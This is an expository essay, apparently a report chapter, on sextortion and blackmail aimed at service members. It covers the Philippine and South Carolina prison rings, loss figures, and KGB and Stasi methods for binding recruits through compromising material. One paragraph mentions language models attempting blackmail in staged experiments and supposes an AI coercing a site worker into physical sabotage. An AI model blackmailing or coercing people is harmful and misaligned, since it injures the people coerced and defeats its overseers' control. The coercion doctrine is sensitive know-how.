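# Sextortion and Blackmail as Coercion of Military and Critical-Infrastructure Personnel

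## What blackmail, sextortion and kompromat are, and who is exposed to them

Blackmail is a demand backed by a threat to reveal something the target wants hidden. It is called sextortion when the hidden material is sexual, usually images or a recorded video call. Criminals have sextorted hundreds of US service members since about 2012, mostly for money. Intelligence services have used compromising material for much longer to recruit people with access to secrets. Both practices raise the question of how much such a threat can make operators do. Operators are people whose physical or system access lets them run, stop or damage a weapon, a plant or a network.

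In a hypothetical case, a twenty-year-old missile technician is a few months into his first posting. On Saturday night, a woman he met online that afternoon persuades him to undress on a video call. On Sunday he receives the recording, the names of his mother, his girlfriend and his chief, and a demand for $500 by evening. He might pay, ignore it or tell his chief. The sender could instead use the same recording and names to demand that he photograph a page of a maintenance manual or leave a door unlocked on his next watch.

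Investigators know well how sextortion of service members for money works. *Sextortion Exploitation of U.S. Service Members*, a brochure from the Army's criminal investigators (CID), describes a soldier who accepts a friend request, moves to video chat, and then gets a demand to send $500 to the Philippines by Western Union. He pays, and the perpetrator asks for more. The first demand in Navy cases was usually $500 to $1,500, according to *Navy sees increase in 'sextortion' cases; NCIS warns sailors about online behavior*, a 2016 report in The Day on a rise in cases that reached the submarine base at Groton, Connecticut. Much less is documented about demands for information or access, such as a page from a manual or a door left unlocked.

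### Telling the terms apart

Blackmail relies on a threat, while bribery relies on an offer. Kiener's encyclopedia entry *Coercion* defines a threat as a proposal to make someone worse off if they do not comply, and an offer as a proposal to make them better off if they do. A soldier who turns down a bribe is no worse off than before, but one who refuses a blackmailer may find that his mother has been shown a compromising video of him.

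*Foreign agents preying on disgruntled soldiers, Army intel chief warns* (Navy Times, 2025) reports that the Army's intelligence chief warned the whole force in late 2025 about foreign agents who offer jobs or "easy" money in exchange for white papers and privileged information. The warning went out at the end of a government shutdown, when many people with top-secret access were short of money. Bribery can turn into blackmail, because once a soldier has sold a document, the buyer has proof of a crime and can back the next request with a threat.

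A threat of violence leaves the victim with fewer ways out than blackmail does, because confessing a secret won't prevent an attack. A blackmail victim can sometimes weaken the threat by confessing, though the disclosure itself does him some harm. If he tells his girlfriend and his chief about the video himself, the blackmailer has much less to threaten him with.

US law also punishes extortion by threat of violence far more heavily than blackmail. Under the U.S. Code's *Interstate communications* section, someone who sends a threat to kidnap or injure a person in order to extort money faces up to twenty years in prison. The *Blackmail* section carries a maximum of one year and covers only threats to inform on a violation of federal law. Ordinary sextortion falls outside it, because an embarrassing video breaks no federal law. Prosecutors can instead use a clause on threats to reputation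 or, since May 2025, the TAKE IT DOWN Act. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The TAKE IT DOWN Act*, that law made it a federal crime to threaten to publish someone's intimate images in order to intimidate, coerce or extort.

A blackmailer can threaten a disclosure that would be proper in itself. In Kiener's example, someone threatens to report a person's crimes to the police unless that person enrolls in a clinical trial. Reporting the crimes wrongs nobody, and the wrong is in making the report depend on the demand. Publishing a stranger's sexual images, by contrast, is wrong with or without a demand. When the target has a security clearance, the security officer is entitled to know some of what a blackmailer might threaten to reveal, such as a hidden foreign girlfriend or a gambling debt.

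Kompromat, a Russian contraction of "compromising material," refers to the material itself, whether or not anyone has used it to make a demand. A security service may gather, stage or forge it, keep it for years, and then use it to smear or pressure someone. Ordinary scammers can now forge such material too. Brading, in *Sextortion targeting DAF’s youngest members, AFOSI warns*, a 2025 article from the Air Force Office of Special Investigations (OSI), quotes an agent who lists doctored photos and AI-generated deepfakes among their tools.

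A honey trap is a romantic or sexual approach by someone who conceals whom they work for. It can yield kompromat, but affection alone may be enough to get the target to cooperate. In *‘Are you a spy?’ Army warns against falling for a honeypot*, Slayton (2026) describes a retired lieutenant colonel, a contractor for the command that runs US nuclear forces, who pleaded guilty to conspiring to send classified information to someone claiming to be a woman on a dating site. The messages addressed him as "Beloved Dave." Slayton mentions no threat, so the case should not be counted as recruitment by blackmail.

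The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coercion* sets out the conditions for coercion that the philosopher Robert Nozick proposed in 1969. Somewhat simplified, the coercer communicates a threat, the target finds it credible, the target does what the coercer wants, and the threat is part of the reason. The requirement that the target comply is the most relevant one for operators, but Kiener notes that many later writers drop it and treat coercion as a technique, whether or not it works.

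*Sextortion*, a 2016 Military Times article by Myers, describes a junior sailor whose blackmailer demanded $150. The sailor told his supervisor, who tested whether the threat was credible by asking if the scammer had the name of anybody he knew. Apparently the scammer did not. The sailor reported the matter and never paid. He was a victim of sextortion but was not coerced into anything, and a tally of sextortion reports counts him together with people who paid thousands of dollars.

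### Money, information and physical acts

A blackmailer can demand money, information or a physical act. According to Army CID's prevention flyer *Sextortion* (2023), the majority of offenses involve demands for money. The information might be a document, a ship's schedule or a password. The physical act might be opening a gate, plugging in a drive or closing a valve, and it can also be an omission, such as ignoring an alarm.

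These demands have very different consequences for the victim. Paying $500 empties one person's account, and the payer commits no crime. Passing classified information is a serious crime, though a person can do it alone while the plant keeps running. An act on site happens at a set time, often in front of colleagues and cameras, and may kill people. Kiener notes that a threat to break someone's windows may well count as wrongful pressure, but no one would excuse a killing because of it. Similarly, a humiliating video can explain a wire transfer but would be a poor excuse for sabotage, as most sailors presumably know.

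Military investigators warn that extortionists may demand more than money. Army CID (2017) said that extortionists want "money or favors" and may follow the first payment with demands for more money, more sexual images, sensitive military information, or access to Army systems and facilities. Army CID (2019) repeated the list almost word for word. An Air Force agent made the same point about military information in USAFE's *Sextortion*. Neither Army release describes a soldier who received a demand for information or access, so the list is better evidence of what investigators fear than of what extortionists have done.

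"Access" covers both information, such as a password, and acts, such as swiping a badge for a stranger. More sexual images are of little use to a thief except as new material for the threat.

Some blackmailers who demand conduct rather than money have nothing to do with espionage. Brading describes current and former partners who threaten to post private images unless the victim stays in the relationship or gives up friendships. This sustained control over a person's actions is closer to what a saboteur would want than a gift-card payment is, but the behavior is private and lawful, and the blackmailer knows the victim well.

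These differences mostly don't matter in law. In England and Wales, section 21 of the *Theft Act 1968* defines blackmail as an unwarranted demand "with menaces," with a view to gain or with intent to cause loss, and says that the nature of the act demanded "is immaterial." The U.S. Code's *Extortion* article, which applies to offenders who are themselves subject to US military law, covers threats made to obtain "anything of value or any acquittance, advantage, or immunity."

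Demands also differ in whether they are repeated. By 2017, CID knew of scammers who threatened to release videos unless they got a second or third payment. A CID spokesman in *Investigators urge vigilance as 'sextortion' scam continues to target Soldiers* (Kimmons, 2017) calls a further demand very likely once the victim has paid. This is because the first payment shows that the victim is willing to pay. Also, a blackmailer could sell back photographic negatives, but nobody can prove that they have deleted a file.

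A blackmailer who wants money can make more by repeating the demand. If the blackmailer wants the victim to do something, how long the coercion must last depends on the act. Getting a door left unlocked on one night requires a victim who stays frightened for a few hours, whereas getting documents over two years requires one who stays frightened throughout, keeps going to work, appears normal and tells nobody.

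### Why service members attract extortionists

CID's brochure gives four reasons why service members are targeted. Most victims are young men, in the Army's case junior enlisted soldiers, who are away from home and keep public profiles online. They also have a steady income and must meet high standards of conduct. Finally, they have security clearances, so they may know things that an adversary wants. The US Department of War gives the same four reasons in nearly the same words, so the two sources amount to a single official judgment.

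That judgment is plausible. A Navy investigator cited in Myers said scammers know that troops get paid on the first and the fifteenth of the month, and that a threat to a career is "terrifying to a young service member." The youngest seem to be the most exposed. The agent cited in Brading saw many cases among 18- and 19-year-olds at Air Force technical schools who had left home weeks or months earlier. Social media also helps scammers apply pressure. According to CID's 2023 flyer, a victim who knows exactly which relatives and friends would see the images is more likely to comply and less willing to report.

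Whether extortionists single out the military is less clear than the warnings imply. In *Don't fall victim to online 'sextortion' scams*, an Air Force article from about 2013, Lea quotes an OSI spokeswoman who could not tell whether perpetrators were targeting troops or running a scam on the general public that also caught troops. There are some signs of targeting. Navy investigators told Myers that early profiles used photographs of real female Marines, and CID's brochure advises suspicion of strangers whose friends lists are mostly military. But Kimmons quotes the CID spokesman calling it a widespread scam that also targets the entire civilian population. Probably some rings choose soldiers and others message everybody.

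Of the four reasons, regular pay and youth attract thieves but matter little to spies. Conduct rules help any blackmailer, because the victim fears his commander as well as his family. A clearance marks someone who knows sensitive information, and losing it can end a career, though the sailor in Myers thought a scammer's threat to get a clearance revoked was probably empty. Hands-on control of a weapon is not among the four, although the CID spokesman in Kimmons does mention access to installations. The official account explains very well why criminals go after service members' pay, but much less well why anyone would expect a sailor to open a hatch for them.

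### Civilian operators

Military investigators produced the published counts of sextortion among people with sensitive access. Reactor operators, grid dispatchers and water-plant staff share only some features with service members, and the concern about them is based on those similarities.

Civilian infrastructure workers have steady pay, and many have an employer and job title that anyone can find online. Their families and coworkers are as easy to reach as a sailor's. Most, however, have no code of conduct that covers their behavior off duty. A dispatcher who undresses on a video call with another adult has embarrassed himself but probably broken no workplace rule, so the threat is more to his marriage and local reputation than to his job. He is also likely to be older than a technical-school airman and to live at home. That removes the loneliness that scammers exploit in recruits, but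 it may put a spouse and children among those who would see the video.

Vetting varies by industry. Civilians who build and maintain nuclear warheads hold security clearances, much as military officers do. US nuclear power plants must run a background investigation and a psychological assessment before they let anyone work unescorted in protected areas, and supervisors must watch for changes in behavior afterward. Grid staff with access to the more important control systems go through a criminal-history check. A water-plant operator typically needs a state license, which involves a test on water treatment.

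Civilians also report these crimes to different agencies. A sailor can go to the Naval Criminal Investigative Service (NCIS), which handles these cases every week. In its 2023 flyer, CID refers even the Army's own civilian employees and contractors to local police and the FBI's internet crime center.

### Two views of what the threat achieves

One view is that blackmail secures obedience because a person who is exposed can lose a marriage, a career and a security clearance at once. Each time the victim complies, they create a secret worse than the original one, so the blackmailer's hold grows stronger over time. People who take this view argue that intelligence services would hardly have kept collecting compromising material for so long if it did not work.

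The other view is that blackmail mostly leads to small payments, panic, silence or a report to the authorities. Frightened people are unpredictable, and even one who has paid may stop answering, confess or kill himself. On this view, a blackmailer can often get a few hundred dollars but can seldom count on the victim to do anything harder.

Which view is right has started to matter for artificial intelligence, partly because language models have attempted blackmail in staged experiments. Another reason is that software can reach some machinery over a network, but it cannot turn a handwheel, carry a drive into a building with no outside connection, or get past the rule that no one may be alone with a US nuclear weapon. An AI system pursuing some result at a guarded site would need a person to do the physical part, and would have to pay, persuade, deceive or threaten that person.

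Reliability matters far more in coercing an insider than in running a scam. A ring that messages thousands of strangers can fail with nearly all of them and still make money. Someone who needs one particular valve closed has perhaps a dozen people to try, and the attempt ends if any of them calls the security office.

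## The sextortion rings that targeted US service members

The best-documented sextortion of US service members came from two groups of criminals seeking money. In the Philippines, people working in offices recorded men on video calls and threatened to send the recordings to the men's families. In South Carolina, prison inmates traded photographs with men on dating sites, then claimed that the woman in the pictures was underage and threatened to call the police. American investigators had far more success against the inmates.

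### The Philippine rings

The earliest ring in the military's accounts came to light in November 2012. According to an OSI report that Lea summarized, Facebook's security team identified 21 employees of a Philippine web company who had reportedly targeted hundreds of US soldiers and sailors for more than a year. That is at most a few targets a month per employee, so they probably also had civilian victims or other work. OSI did not know how many military personnel had fallen for scams of this kind, and Lea mentions no arrests.

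Facebook's Singapore office also alerted NCIS when the scam first appeared. Sailors and Marines had reported many Philippine accounts to the company as likely scammers, Myers writes. These accounts may have belonged to the same ring, though neither Lea nor Myers makes the connection.

By February 2015, twelve NCIS field offices around the world had opened 38 cases. NCIS's *Online ‘Sextortion’ Scheme Targets Service Members* (2015) describes the most common victim in the Navy and Marine Corps as a man aged 19 to 26 in one of the lowest enlisted ranks, E-2 or E-3. In the agency's example, extortionists demanded another $150 from a man who had already paid $300. Some extortionists threatened to post the video on public websites, including the Navy's own.

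Philippine police carried out a much larger operation on April 30 and May 1, 2014, raiding sites in four areas and arresting 58 people. INTERPOL (2014) called it Operation Strikeback. Police forces sharing information through INTERPOL had identified between 190 and 195 people who worked for the networks, so even if all 58 were among them, more than two-thirds remained free.

Most of the known victims in Strikeback were not American. Police had traced victims to Indonesia, the Philippines, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States, and suspected more in Australia, Korea and Malaysia. Hong Kong alone had counted more than 530 since the start of 2013, according to SecurityWeek's *Dozens Held in Philippines Over Global ‘Sextortion’ Ring*, and some had paid up to three times before going to the police. INTERPOL did not mention any service members. Strikeback is therefore good evidence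 about the industry that also extorted US troops, but it doesn't show that the industry targeted them.

INTERPOL described sextortion offices that resembled call centers, where workers received training and could earn cash, mobile phones or holidays for meeting their financial targets. Demands ranged from $500 to $15,000. An NCIS intelligence specialist told Myers that in 2016 Philippine police arrested 50 people at an office that had a payroll and paid bonuses to the employees who took the most money. The Strikeback raids two years earlier had evidently not ended the business.

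Lea describes a company, and INTERPOL and Myers describe offices. None of these accounts places a ring in a Philippine prison. The prisoners who sextorted US troops were in South Carolina.

American investigators could do little about the Philippine rings. Most victims had wired their money abroad, and the Philippine authorities generally would not prosecute unless the victim filed a formal complaint in person, according to the U.S. Navy's *NCIS Warns Sailors following Spike in 'Sextortion' Cases* (2016). A sailor who had lost $500 would have had to fly to the Philippines to file one. In most cases, NCIS could not recover the money. By late 2016 it had received about 300 reports of sextortion, and its officials told Myers that they had been unable to prosecute any perpetrators.

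### The false claim that the woman was underage

In the spring of 2016, NCIS was also warning sailors about another version of the scam. Extortionists had begun to find sailors on dating sites that require users to be at least 18. After an exchange of explicit photographs, a man claiming to be the woman's father would get in touch, say that she was a minor, and demand a large sum not to press charges. An NCIS agent at the Groton submarine base said perpetrators were adapting to warier sailors. Indictments two and a half years later showed that many of the extortionists were inmates of South Carolina's state prisons, rather than people in the Philippines, and were using smuggled smartphones.

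*5 Inmates Among 15 Defendants Indicted for Wire Fraud*, a November 2018 release from the U.S. Attorney's Office, District of South Carolina, describes the alleged scheme. From at least 2015 through 2017, the inmates posed as young women on dating sites and sought out young servicemen. They sent nude pictures found on the internet and asked for pictures in return. An inmate then called, posing as the woman's father, and asked for money, often for the counseling and medical bills of his supposedly traumatized daughter. In some cases another inmate called, posing as a police officer, threatened arrest, and demanded more. Friends and relatives outside prison collected the money and passed it on to the inmates.

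Victims of the Philippine scheme feared what their mothers and their chiefs would think of an embarrassing video. Victims of this one believed that they had received sexual images of a child, so they also feared prison, a dishonorable discharge, and being unable to explain themselves to anyone. NCIS spokesman Ed Buice told Myers that the fear "ratchets way up" at this point, and that the victim becomes willing to do anything and pay any amount to keep the secret.

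However, the men had paid to hide an offense that never took place. There was no daughter, and the women in the pictures usually did not know their images were being used. NCIS runs the images from each report through a database of known child victims to make sure that none match. In 2018, a reporter asked whether the servicemen would face discipline, and an NCIS agent replied that they had "committed no crimes themselves" (Jacobo, 2018, *Prison inmates used contraband cellphones in 'sextortion' ring targeting military service members*).

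The extortionists also had strong reasons not to carry out their threat. A convicted robber who reported a sailor to the Navy would have drawn attention to his own illegal phone. But the victim thought he was dealing with an angry father, who would have had good reason to call the police.

The fake officers probably made it harder for victims to seek help. In one case that NCIS described to Myers, the caller claimed to be an NCIS agent. A sailor considering going to NCIS would have believed that it already knew and was advising him to pay. The Navy's 2016 warning addressed this by telling sailors that real investigators notify criminal suspects in person.

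### Operation Surprise Party and the sentences that followed

NCIS opened its investigation, Operation Surprise Party, in January 2017. Army and Air Force investigators, the Internal Revenue Service, the US Marshals and the state prison department joined it. On November 28, 2018, the agencies announced charges against five inmates and ten outside helpers. Jacobo reported that the prisoners were in both North and South Carolina, but the prosecutors' release places all five in the South Carolina system. The North Carolina connection in that release is a helper who lived in Charlotte.

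The operation had cost 442 members of the Army, Navy, Air Force and Marine Corps more than $560,000, according to an NCIS statement quoted in Army Times. NCIS was investigating more than 250 other people. The agent in charge told reporters there were probably more victims.

Eight more inmates, two of whom had murder convictions, were charged in December 2019. Fox News reported that these eight had made at least $144,000 through more than 70 transfers, an average of around $2,000 per transfer if those transfers account for the whole sum.

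Prosecutors then obtained sentences over several years. Jimmy Dunbar, who was already serving thirty years for murder, kidnapping, armed robbery and arson, had played both the woman and her father, according to *SCDC Prisoner Sentenced to Consecutive Federal Prison Term* (2019), a release from the U.S. Attorney's Office, District of South Carolina. (SCDC is the state's Department of Corrections.) The same office announced Wendell Wilkins's sentence in *South Carolina Inmate Sentenced to Federal Prison* (2021) and Dexter Lawrence's in a 2023 release with the same title. Stars and Stripes (2022) covered the case of Darnell Khan, which came between those two. The averages in the table are the total amount taken divided by the number of victims.

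| Inmate | Period of the extortion | Money received | Victims | Average per victim | Federal sentence | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dunbar | Sept. 2016 to Jan. 2017 | about $29,600 | at least 17 | about $1,740 | 46 months | U.S. Attorney's Office |
| Wilkins | Feb. 2016 to Jan. 2018 | at least $74,000 | at least 25 | about $2,960 | 66 months | U.S. Attorney's Office |
| Khan | Jan. to July 2017 | over $60,000 | over 40 | about $1,500 | 7 years | Stars and Stripes |
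| Lawrence | Mar. 2016 to May 2017 | about $60,000 | at least 25 | about $2,400 | 70 months | U.S. Attorney's Office |

These averages are rough because the victim counts are minimums, and any victims investigators missed would lower the averages. Khan still took in over $60,000 in about seven months, using a phone in a prison cell.

Two women who helped from outside the prison collected money on a similar scale, taking in $34,886.73 from 19 service members, an average of about $1,840 each, according to Sharman in *Fifth South Carolina Prisoner Sentenced in “Sextortion” Scams Targeting Military Members*. Sharman also covers a separate state case in which two inmates received sentences of seven and four years for blackmailing an Army veteran, who killed himself moments after they demanded $1,189.

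Investigators learned of another group in December 2017, when a service member died by suicide rather than pay. Its leader, Javarius Teague, was sentenced in May 2024 to 33 months in prison and ordered to pay $2,210 in restitution (U.S. Attorney's Office, District of South Carolina, *SCDC Inmate Sentenced To Federal Prison for Laundering Funds*, 2024). Court documents date his conspiracy from at least 2016 to 2022 (South, *Prisoner sentenced for sextortion scheme targeting troops*, 2024). If those dates are right, Teague's group continued for more than four years after the death that exposed it, and for more than three years after the announcement of Operation Surprise Party. Four of his co-defendants received sentences of between four and fourteen months.

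Smuggled phones made these schemes possible, and the state struggled to shut them off. Prisoners had also used them to coordinate an April 2018 riot that killed seven inmates. The state's prison director, Bryan Stirling, wanted a system that would let through only calls from approved numbers, and he was still asking Congress to let states jam the signals when Lawrence was sentenced in 2023.

### How many victims, and how much they lost

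The military's figures come from different agencies, which counted different things.

| Source | Date | Period | What the figure counts | Losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NCIS | Feb. 2015 | since Aug. 2012 | 38 cases opened and 26 intelligence reports | not given |
| U.S. Navy | May 2016 | since Aug. 2012 | at least 160 service members targeted, with more than 50 confirmed incidents | over $45,000 |
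| Myers | late 2016 | about four years | about 300 reports to NCIS and about 70 to OSI | not given |
| Army Times | Nov. 2018 | since 2015 | 442 victims of the South Carolina prisoners | over $560,000 |
| U.S. Attorney's Office | May 2021 | not given | more than 300 victims of the South Carolina prisoners | over $350,000 |

The Navy's figures for 2016, at least 160 people targeted in May and about 300 reports by the end of the year, can be reconciled. NCIS received more than 120 reports in 2016, up from 60 in 2014, so much of the difference could have built up after May. The 160 was also a minimum, and it covered people "across the country," while sailors and Marines serve worldwide.

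The 2015 figures are harder to reconcile with the later ones. The 38 cases and 26 intelligence reports total 64 over two and a half years, barely more than the 60 reports NCIS later gave for 2014 alone. NCIS most likely did not open a file on every report it received.

Some of the growth came from better reporting. NCIS handed out 109,000 pamphlets in March 2016 alone, according to The Day, and division chief Megan Bolduc told Myers that more people had become willing to come forward. Bolduc also thought the crime itself was increasing, but the figures don't show how much each contributed.

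Losses per victim were modest in the early cases. The Navy's losses totaled $45,000 over a little more than 50 confirmed incidents, or about $900 each. One service member had paid as much as $11,000 and stopped only because his credit cards reached their limit. If the total includes him, the others lost about $700 on average. Air Force victims lost less. An official quoted by Lea (2016) in *AFOSI* said OSI had documented about 40 victims in three years and about $14,000 in losses, or about $350 each.

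The prisoners got more from each victim, about $1,270 if the NCIS total is divided by 442 victims and a little under $1,200 on the prosecutors' minimum figures. This gives some support to Buice's view that the false accusation frightened people more than a video did, though the sums are far short of "any amount." The average also depends on how much the inmates asked for and how much a young enlisted man could raise.

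NCIS and the prosecutors gave different totals for what appears to be the same scheme. NCIS reported 442 victims and $560,000 in losses, while prosecutors reported "more than 300" victims and losses that "exceeded" $350,000. The prosecutors' figures are minimums, so the two accounts are technically compatible. Prosecutors may have counted only the victims they could tie to particular defendants, while NCIS counted everyone its agents had identified, but the prosecutors' release does not give a reason for the difference. Sharman gives a third version, in which more than 350 men lost some $350,000. The NCIS figures are the most specific, but they date from the day of the arrests, before any of the cases had gone through court.

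The four inmates in the first table account for about 107 victims and $224,000. If NCIS counted all of those victims, and none of them twice, the remaining 335 or so lost an average of around $1,000 each. The typical victim probably paid less than the sentencing announcements suggest, since those announcements cover some of the most successful extortionists.

None of these figures shows what share of targets paid. The NCIS agent in charge described the 442 as people who had paid, but nobody knows how many men the inmates approached. The other counts mostly come from people who contacted investigators, so they leave out men who never reported the scheme, whether they paid or just blocked the account. Officials in the Navy, the Air Force and the South Carolina investigation all assumed that the true numbers were higher.

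### Cases since 2019

In late 2016, Army investigators told Myers that they had seen a "handful" of cases but could not give precise figures. CID received 56 reports in 2019, 147 in 2020 and 132 in 2021, and victims lost about $428,000 between 2019 and 2022, according to Sputnik's *US Army Sees Near Threefold Uptick in Sextortion Cases* (2022).

These figures need some caution because Sputnik, a Russian state outlet, was relaying data that CID had given to the American news site Military.com. They also include reports from soldiers' families, and the article combines sextortion with "revenge porn," which need not involve a demand. Still, the amounts fit the earlier pattern. Dividing the losses by the 335 reports from 2019 to 2021 gives a little under $1,300 per report, and the true average must be lower because the loss total extends into 2022.

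The jump came in 2020, the first year of the pandemic, when soldiers spent more time alone and online. The total fell only slightly in 2021.

Public counts of military cases become scarce after that. The 2025 OSI warning that Brading reported gives no number for the Air Force, though it mentions many technical-school cases from a region that covers Texas, New Mexico, Arizona and Louisiana. To show the trend, Brading uses national figures from the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, which received 10,731 reports of financial sextortion in 2022 and 26,718 in 2023. Those reports concern children, so they are weak evidence of how many airmen are victims, although an 18-year-old trainee is only just outside that age group.

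The scam had changed somewhat by then. The OSI agent in Brading's article warned about demands for gift cards and cryptocurrency, whereas early victims had paid through Western Union. Deepfakes are a more important change, because earlier extortionists needed the victim to undress on camera or send a photograph, while someone who can forge a convincing picture needs only his face. Brading does not say how many airmen have faced threats based on forged images, so it isn't clear whether such threats are already common. Paying still brought further demands, and some airmen had spent thousands of dollars, often money they did not have.

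Prosecutors have become better at reaching extortionists overseas. In February 2026, Nigeria extradited a man to face charges connected with the sextortion and death of a young man in Pennsylvania, according to the Justice Department (2026). Nigerian police had arrested him in August 2023, two and a half years earlier. On December 4, 2026, the department linked 13 men to sextortion cases in Côte d'Ivoire and Nigeria involving American children who had died, and eight more defendants were awaiting trial in Côte d'Ivoire, according to EconoTimes' *Justice Department Details Cross-Border Sextortion Cases Tied to U.S. Child Deaths*.

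Neither case has a stated connection to the military, but they matter here because OSI had already named Côte d'Ivoire and the Philippines as particular concerns in 2016, when the services had no way to bring anyone there to court. Extortionists in West Africa now run some risk of arrest, which seems to have come mainly from cases in which a young person died. Authorities are unlikely to make the same effort over a sailor's lost $700.

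### What the extortionists asked for

The extortionists in all of these rings demanded money. Investigators have warned that such rings might also demand secrets or access, but neither the indictments nor the accounts of the Philippine rings include such a demand. South Carolina prosecutors charged wire fraud, extortion and money laundering. The inmates asked for "other personal information" along with the nude photographs while they were still posing as the young woman, before they made any threat. They presumably wanted it to make the later threat more convincing.

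The business model largely explains why the rings sought money rather than military information. A worker in a Philippine office earned a bonus for money collected and would have gained nothing from a ship's schedule. An inmate could spend a wire transfer from his prison account within days, but to profit from a password he would have had to find a buyer from his cell, and potential buyers would have had every reason to suspect a trap. Sanjay Virmani, who directed INTERPOL's Digital Crime Centre, said that the networks had "just one goal in mind: to make money."

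Another possible explanation is that cases with other demands exist but never become public. If an extortionist asked a submariner for a patrol date, counterintelligence officers would probably take over, and they would have good reasons to keep the case quiet. The press releases come from the fraud side of law enforcement, so they would look much the same whether or not such cases existed.

The cases show that strangers with a phone and a false story could get around $1,000 each from hundreds of young servicemen, many of whom believed they were facing prison. No one in these rings is publicly known to have demanded that a victim hand over a document or unlock a door, so the cases don't indicate how the men would have responded.

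## The view that blackmail secures obedience

Officers who used blackmail and investigators who try to stop it have argued most confidently that it can control someone. Ed Buice, the NCIS spokesman, made the boldest claim, telling Myers that a serviceman who believes he has received sexual images of a child is "willing to do anything." Other officials told Myers they feared that foreign enemies would use the scammers' tricks to get sensitive information. Katherine McDonald, an NCIS intelligence specialist, said people asked why the agency cared about a man who dropped his pants and paid $200 to a foreigner. She answered that the victim might harm himself and that many victims hold security clearances.

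Extortionists had asked the men Buice was describing only for money, so "anything" was a guess. Soviet and East German intelligence officers did ask for more. For decades they used compromising material to recruit people, and their instructors wrote down how to do it, along with many warnings.

### What KGB officers taught about compromising material

In the early 1960s the KGB trained its officers to work out what might lead an American official to cooperate. In *The Practice of Recruiting Americans in the USA and Third Countries*, Bruslov, Skvortsov and colleagues listed motives for government employees, starting with sympathy for the Soviet Union and then resentment of Washington's strictness toward its own staff. The last entry pairs money troubles with "serious compromising information which could cost him his job," which excludes an affair that an employer would overlook.

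The CIA's *KGB Training Manual on Operations Against Americans* (1968) is a covering memo for what appears to be the same text under a slightly different title. Its writer dated the text to 1962 and said the agency's observations abroad confirmed that the KGB was following it. The writer's evidence was a rise in operations against American embassies and other installations, which supports the manual in general but is not evidence about blackmail in particular.

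The Interpreter, an online magazine about Russia, obtained a 1969 KGB manual and published English notes on it. According to *Notes on Recruitment of Agents’ Networks* (2018), KGB instructors treated the threat of exposure as one psychological lever among several, along with vanity, envy, jealousy and love. The threat worked only on someone who was hiding the compromising fact and feared that it would become public. Officers had to judge this by the morals of the target's country, since some Western societies ignored sexual conduct that would have been shameful in the Soviet Union. They also needed documents or photographs, which could be very hard to get.

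The instructors advised recruiters to appear to be offering the target help out of a bad situation rather than pressing him directly. This presumably made it easier for him to agree, because he could tell himself he was accepting a favor.

In one of the manual's examples, a female agent gained enough of a diplomat's trust to read his letters and get the key to his safe. Her handlers, who knew he was a coward, showed him that secret documents had left his safe, and he agreed to cooperate to save his career. The KGB blackmailed him over its own theft of the documents rather than a sexual secret.

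After this story, the instructors warned that some targets had agreed to cooperate, then backed out and reported the approach to their own counterintelligence service. They told officers not to regard anyone recruited with kompromat as reliable, especially if he was hostile to the socialist countries.

KGB officers had voiced similar doubts long before. In *An Inside Look at Soviet Counterintelligence in the mid-1950s*, Kovacevic (2023) examines the transcript of a July 1955 meeting in Moscow about the KGB's Latvian branch, which had been recruiting foreign sailors. An official named Kopytov called for "systematic checks" on agents the branch had recruited with compromising material. Kovacevic describes sexual blackmail as one of the tactics Soviet counterintelligence used most often in the Cold War, so Kopytov was asking officers to keep checking these agents, not to stop recruiting people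 this way.

By 1989 the KGB's academy had turned that caution into a procedure. In The Interpreter's *Notes on Political Espionage from USSR Territory*, the instructors state that counterintelligence officers "often" used compromising material on foreigners inside the Soviet Union, and that the practice had justified itself. But they expected such a recruit to change his attitude once he got home, so intelligence officers were to give him political or financial reasons to cooperate in good time. The instructors called it "especially risky" to hand a recruit over to officers abroad before he had been tested in practical work, because coercion could leave him disliking the service and privately resisting the promise he had made.

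For more than thirty years, the KGB held fairly consistently that compromising material was a good way to get a first agreement from a foreigner in Moscow, but officers wanted some other hold on him to keep him working in London or Washington.

### How a first act binds the person

A victim's earlier compliance can keep him obedient. Suppose a clerk at an embassy is having an affair, and a foreign intelligence officer who has photographs asks him for the embassy's internal telephone list. If the clerk told his ambassador at this point, he would be embarrassed and might lose his marriage and his posting. The list seems harmless, so he hands it over. If he confesses the next day, he must also explain why he gave a foreign intelligence service what it wanted. The officer then asks for a classified cable. Once the clerk has delivered that, a confession may put him in prison.

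The cost of telling therefore rises with every delivery, while each new delivery adds only a little to what he already faces.

KGB instructors relied on this process deliberately. The 1989 manual tells officers to strengthen a recruitment "above all" by setting tasks that break the laws or moral norms of the recruit's own country, which "makes it impossible or difficult for him to refuse" later. When a recruit had no secrets to give, officers made up work that would leave him feeling like a spy. They had him collect compromising facts about his countrymen or pass on gossip from his embassy. They might send a student home for the holidays to fetch a planted package from a hiding place. The gossip was sometimes useful too, since Soviet officials could expel people because of it.

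This procedure can begin without kompromat. The KGB recommended it for all recruits, including people who volunteered out of conviction or for cash. A clerk who was blackmailed and one who spied for money are in much the same position after each has delivered ten documents, so it is hard to attribute the blackmailed clerk's later obedience to the original threat.

Even without a spy's involvement, a person can make himself easier to blackmail by lying. *Cloak and Dagger Boys in Our Midst* (Neale, 1966), an essay by an Army intelligence colonel at the US Army War College, retells the case of John Profumo, Britain's war secretary. In March 1963 Profumo told the House of Commons that there had been no impropriety in his friendship with Christine Keeler, who by her own account was also sleeping with the Soviet assistant naval attaché. In June he admitted the lie and resigned, and the House held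 him in contempt for it. For the roughly ten weeks in between, anyone with proof of the affair would have had a stronger hold on him than before he spoke. Keeler later reflected that a hidden camera in her bedroom would have left him open to "the blackmail of a spy." As far as Lord Denning's official inquiry could tell, no secrets leaked, so the case shows that a powerful man would lie to Parliament to hide an affair, but not what he would have done for a blackmailer.

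A secret can also keep a person quiet when he refuses to cooperate. In *The Theory and Practice of Soviet Intelligence*, the former Soviet intelligence officer Alexander Orlov wrote that his service had considerable success with gay diplomats, whom it sent to approach other gay diplomats. He said that even those who declined did not denounce the recruiter. He credited mutual loyalty, but fear is at least as likely an explanation, because a diplomat who reported the approach would have had to explain why the recruiter had chosen him. This silence protects the recruiter from arrest and lets him try someone else, but it gets him no documents.

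### The Stasi's "fist-security"

The Ministry for State Security, or Stasi, was East Germany's secret police. Its foreign-espionage arm, the HV A, worked mainly against West Germany. In *Motivation for Intelligence-Service Work* (2023), Helmut Müller-Enbergs, a historian who spent decades at the agency that holds the Stasi's files, reports that the HV A's regulations never mentioned blackmail by name. They referred instead to a "basis of compromising material" or to a recruit's "will to make amends."

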